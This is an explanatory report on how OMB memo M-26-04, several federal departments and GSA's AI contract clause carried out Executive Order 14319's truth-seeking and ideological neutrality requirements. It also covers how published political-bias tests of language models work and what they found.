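# How OMB and federal agencies have carried out the Unbiased AI Principles of Executive Order 14319

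## What did the order require, and did OMB act on time?

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", restricts which AI language models US federal agencies may buy. President Donald Trump signed it on July 23, 2025, the same day the White House published its AI Action Plan, a wider set of policy proposals. An executive order instructs the executive branch, so this one affects private companies only through the contracts agencies sign. It covers large language models (LLMs), defined as generative AI models trained on vast, diverse data to answer users' prompts in natural language. Agencies may buy only LLMs developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

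The order assigns most of the work to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to agencies, and to agency heads. OMB had 120 days to write the guidance, and agency heads then had to put the principles into their contracts and procedures. The order's text gives little more than a consulting role to the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from. But David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who designed the order with his colleague Sriram Krishnan, told reporters on signing day that GSA would draft the contract language (Axios, 2025). GSA's terms were not due to take effect until October 19, 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

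### The complaint behind the order

The full text of the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), opens with the charge that developers have built ideologies and social agendas into AI models, making them less accurate. The only ideology Trump names there is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), the usual label for programmes meant to widen the representation of minorities and women. The order describes DEI in AI broadly, including the suppression of facts about race or sex, the manipulation of racial representation in outputs, and even the mere "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

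The order cites three incidents as evidence, without naming the companies involved. When asked for pictures of Vikings, the Founding Fathers or the Pope, one model drew them as people of another race or sex. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" another person even if necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Washington Technology's *White House seeks industry input as it crafts “anti-woke” AI guidelines* (2025) reported that Krishnan has pointed to Google's image generator as an example of the first kind of incident.

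Two of the three incidents involve images, but the order defines an LLM as a model that gives natural-language answers. The mandatory part of the order therefore does not cover models that only generate images, and Trump left it to OMB to suggest when agencies should apply the rules to them.

Krishnan and Sacks, who helped write the order, also described its target differently. Krishnan said the government objects to developers injecting any ideology. Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", and *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a White House fact sheet released with the order, also puts more emphasis on DEI.

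### The two principles

The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is ...".

The order's ideological neutrality principle applies to both LLMs and their developers. LLMs must be neutral and nonpartisan, and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". DEI is the order's only example of such a dogma. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user's prompt called for those judgments or they are "otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

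Under that exception, if an employee asks a chatbot for the best case against a carbon tax and gets a one-sided answer, the developer has broken no rule, because the user asked for one side. A developer that tells its model to favour a particular position on a disputed question also appears to be within the rule if the user can readily see that instruction, but is in breach if the instruction is hidden. So for developers the second principle works partly as a disclosure rule, which fits Krishnan's description of the aim as keeping out models with "a hidden agenda".

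The disclosure exception is attached to the sentence about developers, so it is unclear whether disclosure also excuses a model that fails the flat requirement to be neutral. Because that sentence covers only what developers do "intentionally," an unintended slant picked up from training data would not breach it, though it might breach the neutrality requirement. It is also unclear who has to see the disclosure. The exception refers to the end user, but elsewhere the order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents, without specifying to whom. A contracting officer could have a model's instructions on file while the employee using it has never seen them.

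The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called neutrality "an impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends, Axios reported. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted by Washington Technology, argued that true political neutrality is impossible in both theory and practice because what seems neutral to one person can seem biased to another. If they are right, an agency cannot check whether a model is neutral, but it can check whether a vendor made the required disclosures, a requirement that is much easier to write into a contract.

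### How federal agencies buy software

In a stand-alone purchase, an agency publishes a solicitation, companies submit offers, and the agency signs a contract with the winner. For ordinary commercial products, agencies can take a shorter route through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of long-term, government-wide contracts with commercial sellers. GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule* puts the catalogue at millions of products and services. An agency places its order under an existing contract but must still follow federal ordering rules, such as obtaining quotes. GSA's *OneGov IT* confirms that these rules apply even to purchases at the discounts GSA has negotiated for the whole government.

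Many contracts also contain options, which give only the government the right to extend the contract or buy more under it later. A contract that predates the order can therefore run for years without anyone signing a new one.

Agencies have historically bought software through resellers, as GSA (2025) acknowledged when it announced a shift towards dealing directly with manufacturers. The company that signs the contract is therefore often not the one that trained the model, which complicates an order that places its obligations on "the vendor". A reseller can promise that a model is neutral, but it cannot retrain the model and may not know what instructions the developer gave it. OMB's eventual guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), concedes that the information available from a reseller depends on the developer's willingness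 to cooperate.

### What OMB and the agencies had to do

Section 4(a) of the order gave OMB 120 days to issue guidance, in consultation with GSA, the government's procurement policy chief and the White House science office. The guidance had to do five things:

1. Account for technical limitations in complying with the order.
2. Let vendors satisfy the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions that shape all its answers), specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Where practicable, OMB was to avoid requiring model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, or other sensitive technical data.
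3. Avoid over-prescription, and leave vendors free to comply in different ways.
4. Set out factors for agency heads to consider when deciding whether to apply the principles to LLMs that agencies build themselves and to AI models other than LLMs.
5. Make exceptions, as appropriate, for LLMs in national security systems.

Most items on this list limit what OMB can do. Only the fourth could lead to a wider rule, and it leaves that decision to each agency. The instructions are fairly cautious for an order with such a combative title.

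Section 4(b) then gave agency heads three duties:

- **New contracts.** Every LLM contract that an agency enters into after the date of OMB's guidance must require the model to comply with the principles. It must also make the vendor pay decommissioning costs if the agency terminates the contract because the vendor failed to comply with it.
- **Existing contracts.** Agencies must add the same terms to LLM contracts already in force, "to the extent practicable and consistent with contract terms".
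- **Procedures.** Within 90 days of the guidance, each agency must adopt procedures to ensure that the LLMs it buys comply.

The order's one financial penalty is a charge to the vendor for decommissioning costs, meaning the cost of taking a model out of use. The vendor owes this only if the agency finds that the vendor is not complying, allows "a reasonable period to cure" (time to fix the problem), and then terminates the contract because the vendor has not fixed it. The order does not set the length of the cure period, cap the charge, or define which costs count, so whoever drafts the contract has to settle those terms.

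Agency heads must carry out these duties only to the extent "consistent with applicable law", so the order cannot override a procurement statute. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The order therefore gives no grounds to sue to a company that loses a sale to a model it considers biased, a citizen who gets a slanted answer from a federal chatbot, or anyone who wants to hold OMB to its deadline. Pressure to comply has to come from inside the executive branch or, once the terms are in a contract, from the agency that signed it.

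Section 5(c) does not rule out constitutional objections, because those would not depend on the order. On the day the order was signed, the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed to Supreme Court rulings that the government may not use its spending to control contractors' speech outside the scope of the contract. Under those rulings, a term about the model an agency buys looks safer than a demand about the version the company sells to everyone else.

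### The November deadline

OMB issued its guidance 21 days late. The order was signed on July 23, 2025, so the 120-day deadline fell on November 20. *AI Meets DEI Navigating the Woke AI Executive Order*, a commentary on the order, gives the same deadline. Vought's guidance, memorandum M-26-04, is dated December 11.

| Date | Event | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|
| July 23, 2025 | Trump signs the order | 0 |
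| September 26, 2025 | OMB invites companies to listening sessions | 65 |
| October 1, 2025 | Government shutdown begins | 70 |
| November 12, 2025 | Shutdown ends | 112 |
| November 20, 2025 | OMB's deadline | 120 |
| December 11, 2025 | OMB issues M-26-04 | 141 |
| March 11, 2026 | Agencies' deadline for procedures | 231 |

Vought did not explain the delay. He wrote that the memo "fulfills" OMB's duty under section 4 but did not mention the deadline. Neither Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), published the day the memo was released, nor Kraus's *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order* (2025), published the next day, gives a reason, and no later official statement about the delay has surfaced.

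The government shutdown is an obvious possible explanation for the delay. Much of the federal government closed on October 1 for lack of funding (Asian Journal, *Longest government shutdown ends after 43 days of gridlock*, 2025) and reopened only when Trump signed a funding bill on November 12 (Freking, Cappelletti and Brown, *Trump makes it official*, Associated Press, 2025). The closure took up 43 of OMB's 120 days and ended with eight left. During the shutdown, Jean-Paul Bergeaux of the security contractor GuidePoint predicted that agency leaders would miss deadlines in Trump's AI orders because their staff were absent (interview in GovCIO Media & Research, *How AI Developments Could Shake Out After Shutdown*). OMB could also have cited section 5(b) of the order, which makes implementation "subject to the availability of appropriations", to justify a delay.

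Still, this is an inference and should be treated with care. The administration publicly cited the shutdown when it moved another AI deadline that season, the date for agencies to publish their lists of AI uses, from December 2 to January 28, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. It made no such public statement about M-26-04. OMB was also still at an early stage when the shutdown began. Its September 26 notice, *AI Transparency Listening Session* (2025), gave companies until October 3 to ask for a place in sessions that would inform the guidance. The topics included questions as basic as how developers handled neutrality and whether they gave their models instructions about political subjects. More than half of the 120 days had passed by then, so OMB might well have run late even without a shutdown.

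OMB's three-week delay was short by the standards of federal AI policy. Trump's first-term order on trustworthy AI, which Executive Order 14319 names as its foundation, and a 2020 statute together required OMB guidance on AI by June 2021. Hickok (2026), who lobbied for that guidance for years, recalls in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OMB first published such guidance in 2024.

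OMB's delay pushed back the agencies' duties, because these ran from the date of the guidance, not the date of the order. An LLM contract signed on December 1 would have needed the new terms if OMB had issued the guidance on time. Instead, it counted as an existing contract, which the agency had to revise only where practicable. Agencies also had 90 days to adopt procedures. Because OMB issued the guidance on December 11 instead of November 20, that deadline moved from February 18, 2026, to March 11, the date Vought wrote into the memo. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported the Defense Department's guidance to its buyers on October 23, more than seven months after the deadline.

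## What must agencies ask of companies that sell them language models?

OMB's memo M-26-04 requires agencies to write the Unbiased AI Principles into their LLM purchase contracts and to get enough information from each vendor to judge whether its model complies. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's briefing for contractors, stresses that the memo does not ban any particular model. The memo also does not tell agencies to run their own tests. Compliance mostly involves paperwork, and each agency has a lot of say over how much to request.

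### Which purchases the memo covers

The rules apply to any LLM an agency buys, however the agency plans to deploy, modify or use it. They also cover LLMs built into other products, so an agency buying such a product must ask about its LLM too. Vought accepts that the two principles will not always matter equally. For example, he expects truth-seeking to be more relevant than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

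The requirements do not cover national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence and military systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the requirements to these systems where practicable. Models acquired under a free, open-source license are also exempt, but agencies should still have a procedure for checking them against the principles before using them.

M-26-04 does not apply to AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administrative purposes, such as a chatbot that an engineering firm chooses to use to tidy up its invoices. The memo does apply if the contract calls for a chatbot.

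The memo does little about image generators, although they feature prominently in the problems the order describes. When agencies buy image, voice or multimodal tools, they must use the guidance to shape their documentation requests, but only "where practicable". Crowell & Moring also found this flexibility notable.

The memo has a heading for the factors agencies should weigh before applying the principles to such tools or to LLMs they build themselves, but the text under it mostly describes documentation. For a model built in-house, the documentation covers how the agency trained and evaluated it, what controls it has, and how the development team handles user feedback. This is useful to an agency that has already decided to apply the principles, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to apply them.

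### New and existing contracts

Agencies must include "contractual requirements addressing compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles" in any solicitation or order for an LLM that they issue after December 11, 2025. On an ordinary reading, an "order" includes a purchase under an older umbrella contract, such as one on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, so an agency could not avoid the terms by buying through a contract that GSA signed in 2023.

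The executive order instead covers every LLM contract entered into after the date of the guidance. Suppose an agency asked for offers in November 2025 and signed a contract in January 2026. The executive order requires the new terms in that contract, but the memo's rule for new purchases appears not to, because the agency asked for offers before the memo was issued.

The memo says agencies "should, to the extent practicable", add the terms to existing contracts. They should do so before using an option that extends the contract. This deadline does not apply to an option that only adds licenses, and a contract with no extension option has no deadline.

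The procedures that agencies had to adopt by March 11, 2026 must also give employees a way to report LLM outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, two years after its issue, unless the OMB director decides otherwise. The executive order has no expiry date, so agency heads' duties would continue after OMB's instructions for carrying them out expired.

### Two levels of disclosure

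Agencies must request the minimum set of documents in every LLM solicitation. They may ask for more, depending on how they plan to use the model. Vought suggests that LLMs serving the public may need extra scrutiny.

| Level | Item | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Acceptable use policy | The developer's account of appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| Minimum | Model, system or data card | A summary that often covers training, known risks and test scores |
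| Minimum | User resources | Tutorials, developer guides and similar help |
| Minimum | Feedback channel | An inbox or contact for reporting outputs that violate the principles |
| Enhanced | Training and instructions | Steps affecting factual accuracy, system prompts, content filters, adversarial testing for bias, training done abroad, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators |
| Enhanced | Model evaluations | Results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, and benchmark scores |
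| Enhanced | Enterprise controls | Tools for adding instructions, comparing outputs or showing sources |
| Enhanced | Third-party changes | Filters, prompts or further training added by a vendor that did not develop the model |

The minimum requirements are not demanding. Crowell & Moring noted that many developers already publish at least some of this material. None of the required documents has to address political slant, and an acceptable use policy mainly covers how customers use the model. The memo includes bias evaluations only at the optional level, although Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias.

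Asking for the system prompt is also optional, so an agency can request everything on the minimum list without seeing it. This is odd, because the order is meant to prevent hidden political judgments, and the system prompt is an obvious place to look for them.

However, the appendix states that agencies "must obtain sufficient information from the vendor" to determine whether an LLM complies. An agency holding only a usage policy, a tutorial and a vague model card would struggle to claim it had done this. But the memo does not define "sufficient", so each agency has to decide for itself.

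Resellers may have to supply documents that only the developer can write, so Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) advises contractors to include the same documentation requirements in their agreements with developers.

### Material requirements and vendors' liability

The memo says agencies "should" label relevant requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, which marks those requirements as essential to the deal. The label's stated purpose is to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

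It is unclear which requirements are labeled material. Vought refers to those "identified in (a) and (b)", and elsewhere in the appendix he uses the same letters for the two disclosure lists. Crowell & Moring takes the passage to mean those lists, which would make the documents material. The Energy Department's acquisition letter of May 8, 2026 instead applies the label to the contract's requirements to comply with the principles. The difference matters to a vendor that has handed over every document but whose chatbot gives slanted answers.

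Lawyers see risks beyond losing the contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists challenges from rival bidders, suspension or debarment from federal contracting, and liability under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. The lawyer Philip Lee warned in *Flag On The Field* (The Government Contractor, 2026) that the False Claims Act risk grows if federal employees report violations through the channels that agencies must create.

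A vendor can face such a claim without signing a false statement. K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026) explains that, under a theory called implied certification, a company can be liable if it knowingly misrepresents its compliance with a requirement that is material to the government's decision to pay.

But in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, the Supreme Court treated labeling a term "material" as relevant but not decisive, according to Thompson Grants' *Be Careful What Certifications You Sign (Even Those You Don’t Sign)*. Materiality depends on whether the violation would have influenced the decision to pay. NYU's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025) points out that this is harder to prove for AI, because agencies knowingly buy systems whose performance is uncertain.

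False disclosures therefore look riskier for vendors than slanted answers. If a company gives an agency one system prompt and knowingly runs another, an investigator can compare the two. But if its chatbot gives a slanted answer about tariffs, the government would have to show that the answer broke the contract, that the company knew it did, and that the agency would have cared enough to withhold payment.

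### Where the memo departs from the order

Vought's memo restates both principles almost word for word, but drops "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas" and doesn't mention DEI anywhere else. Vought did not explain the change. OMB cannot amend an executive order, so the order itself still includes the example. But agencies that copy their contract language from the memo will use a rule that names no ideology. That wording is closer to Krishnan's account of the order's target than to Sacks's, which centered on DEI.

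The memo also leaves out the order's term on decommissioning costs. Agency heads must still include that term because the order requires it, but a contracting officer working only from the memo could easily miss it.

Trump had also told OMB to account for technical limitations. The memo allows for limits on what a reseller can find out, but it does not discuss the limits of the models themselves, such as their tendency to state falsehoods confidently.

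Neither document sets a test score that a model must reach, understandably, because experts do not agree on what a perfect score would mean. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) offers eight techniques that only approximate neutrality. The memo comes closest to a concrete test in its enhanced level, where it gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias evaluation.

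### How a prompt pair works

A prompt pair is two requests that differ only in their political direction. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives an example about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. One prompt asks the model to argue that the law strengthens healthcare, and the other that it weakens healthcare.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for scoring such pairs in its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. A second AI model grades the two answers by choosing one of three verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. For arguments like these, the grader considers each answer's evidence and persuasiveness. The pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5.

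If the model defends the law in three paragraphs with enrollment figures but attacks it in four bullet points with no evidence, the grader might give "similarly helpful" a probability of 0.15, and the pair fails. If both answers are three well-supported paragraphs, the probability might be 0.85, and the pair passes even though each answer is one-sided. Allowing one-sided answers here fits the order's exception for slants that the user requests.

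The final score is the percentage of pairs that pass, so it does not show which way a model leans. A model that fails 50 pairs by always helping the left more gets the same score as one that fails 25 in each direction. A pair can also pass when both answers are equally poor. The grader separately rates each answer for refusals and for how much it acknowledges opposing views.

### What the published tests found

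Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported results for six models on November 13, 2025, four weeks before the memo. Fortune (2025) placed the release in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The test used 1,350 prompt pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

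Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, even though it was one of the models under test. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The two AI graders differed most on Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

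The use of system prompts is a bigger problem for a federal buyer. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its consumer website but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledged that system prompts can appreciably change the results. An agency's version of Claude may run on different instructions, so the published score may not apply to it.

OpenAI had released its own evaluation on October 9, 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic with five versions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, on five kinds of bias:

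- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to engage without good reason

OpenAI reported that bias scores for its GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for its earlier models. Among the earlier models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Charged liberal prompts led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias, partly because most people ask about topics other than politics.

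More recent company figures look similar. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 24, 2026) reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Outside tests have produced less favorable results. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

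Those numbers depended heavily on the instructions. The Post had limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, got similar results with the same instructions and then relaxed them. GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. It fell to 15.8% when the replication also dropped questions on which few Democrats or few Republicans held the position assigned to their side. Claude Opus 4.8's share fell to zero.

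However, under a stricter scoring rule, the replication still found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers. If an agency had capped left-only answers at 20%, whether GPT-5.5 passed would have depended on how the tester worded the instructions and chose the questions. This is a fairly good reason not to put a single pass mark in a government-wide memo.

An even-handed model can still fail the order's other principle, truthfulness. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

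### Should vendors grade themselves?

Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues that OMB relies too much on vendors. Companies can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and they profit from good results. She notes that OMB's April 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, requires independent evaluation, while M-26-04 does not mention it. Vought describes M-26-04 as complementing the earlier memo, so the requirement should still apply, but a contracting officer who read only M-26-04 would not learn of it.

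Hickok also objects that OMB does not specify how much detail a model card needs. She notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and that its later card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". The memo also does not explicitly require developers to disclose the outside datasets and tools that went into a model. The enhanced level does cover changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model, but that is a separate issue.

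She warns that reports of bad outputs go to the vendor, which has an obvious conflict of interest. That is true of the feedback channel in the minimum list, but agencies must also set up their own reporting process for employees. Neither channel has to be public.

Hickok is most critical of the rule for existing contracts, calling its phrase "to the extent practicable" a "massive loophole". Most of the leading developers already had federal contracts, so the strict rule for new purchases might not cover some of the government's largest uses of AI. She wants agencies to review all existing contracts now and suspend those whose models do not comply.

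Some of these objections are to the executive order itself. Its instruction to "avoid over-prescription" makes a detailed template for model cards hard to justify. The order also contains the practicability exception for existing contracts, although OMB weakened the duty further by writing "should".

The order does much less to justify letting vendors evaluate their own models. An agency can run its own prompt pairs on a model before buying it without dictating how the vendor builds the model or needing access to its weights, so OMB could have required such tests without being prescriptive towards vendors. Agencies can still add them, and the Energy Department's letter asks vendors for documentation that supports independent testing, with prompt-pair analysis as an example.

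## What have agencies done to comply?

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to write the Unbiased AI Principles into their procurement policies and give employees a way to report violations. At least four of the 15 cabinet departments have published something on the contract terms, but only Interior is known to have acted before the deadline. There is very little public evidence of the reporting channels.

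Vought did not require agencies to publish these policies or to tell OMB when they had finished them. An agency that has published nothing may therefore have met the March deadline with an internal instruction, and one that issued a document late may still have had a procedure in place by then.

| Agency | Public document | Date in 2026 | Days from the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | Memo on buying AI | January 27 | 43 before |
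| Housing and Urban Development | Instruction and five contract clauses | April 23 | 43 after |
| Energy | Letter with a mandatory clause | May 8 | 58 after |
| GSA | Final AI clause takes effect | October 19 | 222 after |
| Defense | Memo with three templates | October 20 | 223 after |

### Interior, HUD and Energy

The Interior Department memo *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026) directs contracting officers to get enough information from LLM vendors to judge whether their models comply. New contracts must require compliance and identify which requirements are material. Staff must add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, particularly before extending them. The memo has no ready-made clause, so contracting officers must find the wording themselves, with help from the department's lawyers if needed.

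Interior's memo does not set up a way for employees to report biased outputs. Three weeks later, the department issued a staff policy on generative AI, which would have been a natural place for one. *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (McMaster, 2026) calls for channels through which the public can comment on AI-generated content and advises employees to read outputs critically for bias, but it does not mention the principles. Public documents therefore show that Interior did the first half of what was due in March, but not that it did the second.

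The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) signed its instruction on April 23 and posted it on May 20. HUD (2026) created five clauses for AI purchases, which cover matters such as data rights, transparency and testing. According to machine-written summaries on Sweetspot, a site that tracks federal contracts, vendors must document their compliance with the principles within ten business days of the award or of discovering that they are using AI. HUD may also test the systems with its own data. The summaries do not describe a reporting route for HUD employees.

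HUD's clauses apply only to purchases above the micro-purchase threshold, a dollar limit below which agencies can buy with little paperwork. OMB's memo sets no minimum purchase amount. HUD's clauses could therefore leave out some chatbot purchases, because GSA negotiated prices as low as $1 per agency for some chatbots.

The Energy Department went furthest of the three. Its letter contains a full clause that contracting officers must use and that contractors must pass down to subcontractors at every tier. On truthfulness, the vendor promises only that it used reasonably designed processes to promote accurate outputs. It makes a much stronger promise on neutrality, that it "will ensure" the model's default answers do not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. For example, an employee who asks about the minimum wage should get a balanced answer, but one who asks for the case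 against it can get that instead.

This clause goes beyond the order, which is aimed at manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Read literally, the clause also conflicts with the order's truth-seeking principle, because an accurate answer about vaccine safety disadvantages the viewpoint that vaccines are unsafe. A sensible contracting officer would not enforce it that way, but the wording doesn't rule out doing so.

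Under the Department of Energy's contract clause, if a vendor fails to fix a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or terminate the contract. Like OMB's memo, the clause does not mention decommissioning costs, which the order requires contracts to charge to the vendor if the agency terminates for noncompliance.

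The clause also sends employees' reports of bad outputs to the contractor, which gives the Department of Energy summaries only on request, so the department might never learn of a complaint. Energy can argue that this complies with M-26-04, because the memo does not specify who must receive the reports.

The Department of Energy excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run facilities such as the national laboratories. The letter cites the difficulty of applying the policy to research and says further guidance will follow.

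Energy and Interior also use a definition of AI systems, taken from earlier policy, that excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. Energy gives Microsoft Office as an example and applies its letter only when AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase. OMB's memo has no such exception, so an office suite with a built-in chatbot could be exempt from the departments' rules but still subject to OMB's.

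### GSA's first draft

GSA's clause could matter more than any single department's policy, because other agencies buy through GSA's contracts. GSA released the first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, five days before the agencies' deadline. It planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule catalogue in the next update, Refresh 31.

The draft followed the order closely and in places went further. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), the draft required vendors to use commercial efforts to make their systems truthful and neutral. It named DEI as an example of a prohibited dogma, which OMB had dropped from its memo. It also barred vendors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in outputs, and made them liable for reasonable decommissioning costs if GSA's customers terminated a contract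 over the principles.

Two other terms were probably harder for AI companies to accept. The draft prohibited a system from refusing a government request because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Vendors would not have had to retrain their models, but Jenner & Block warned that vendors could not have relied on their standard safety guardrails to refuse a request. The draft also let the government test a system at any time, without notice and without disclosing its questions or methods. Because results on political questions depend heavily on the instructions, a vendor could not have known in advance whether its system would pass.

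GSA initially gave companies two weeks to comment. According to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), GSA then extended the deadline to April 3 and moved the clause to Refresh 32. In its notice of the new deadline, GSA (2026) promised to consider the comments but not to answer them formally.

### The second draft and its critics

GSA's second draft appeared in the Federal Register on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that GSA renamed the clause to refer to data in LLMs instead of AI systems generally. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft's terms include a cap on decommissioning liability, as well as written notice and a chance to fix problems before a termination for cause. The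 draft kept the Unbiased AI Principles and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments.

GSA held a listening session on its draft AI procurement rule on July 14 and took comments until August 3. It received more than 75 comments. Contractors thought the draft had improved but still needed work, according to *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026).

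Many of the companies' objections were about their lack of control over other companies' models. A firm that sells software built on someone else's model can promise to handle government data carefully, but it cannot promise that the model is neutral. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association for commercial contractors, made this point in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which runs a platform that gives customers access to other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does.

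Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to issue one for the whole government. GSA's minor role in the order gives this argument some support, but GSA sets the terms of the contracts it signs, and other agencies can still buy elsewhere.

Nvidia was more concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The June draft required contractors to pass its terms down to the companies behind their models. But if a contractor builds a document-search tool on a downloaded model, the model's publisher has no relationship with the government and never sees its data. The publisher therefore has no reason to accept the terms and may be unable to meet them. Nvidia warned that the draft would in practice shut such models out of federal contracts. Microsoft also raised concerns about open-source and third-party models.

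Civil-liberties groups objected to the principles themselves. Like the companies, they wanted the requirement to follow the principles removed, but for different reasons. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn, a technology-justice group, listed the requirement among their main concerns in a joint letter to GSA. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries later said that an administration could use such terms to push a political agenda on AI vendors.

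### The final clause

GSA announced the final text of the clause on September 28, with an effective date of October 19. It issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its published procurement rules before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and they can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

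The new text replaces the list of principles and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments with a softer version of most of the order's truth-seeking principle. Vendors must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model respond factually and prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

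The clause still serves some of the original purpose. The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the performance problem. Vendors have seven days to report any significant change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful. On request, they must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles, even though the clause no longer lists those principles.

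Nvidia got much of what it wanted. Contractors now have to pass the terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data. They also do not have to pass down the foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose code, training data and weights are all public. This exemption does not cover models with only their weights published.

The clause also covers document and productivity tools with LLM features, which Energy's letter may exempt. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers these tools only if the LLM is a material feature of the product and processes government data. The clause does not apply to a contractor's purely internal use of AI.

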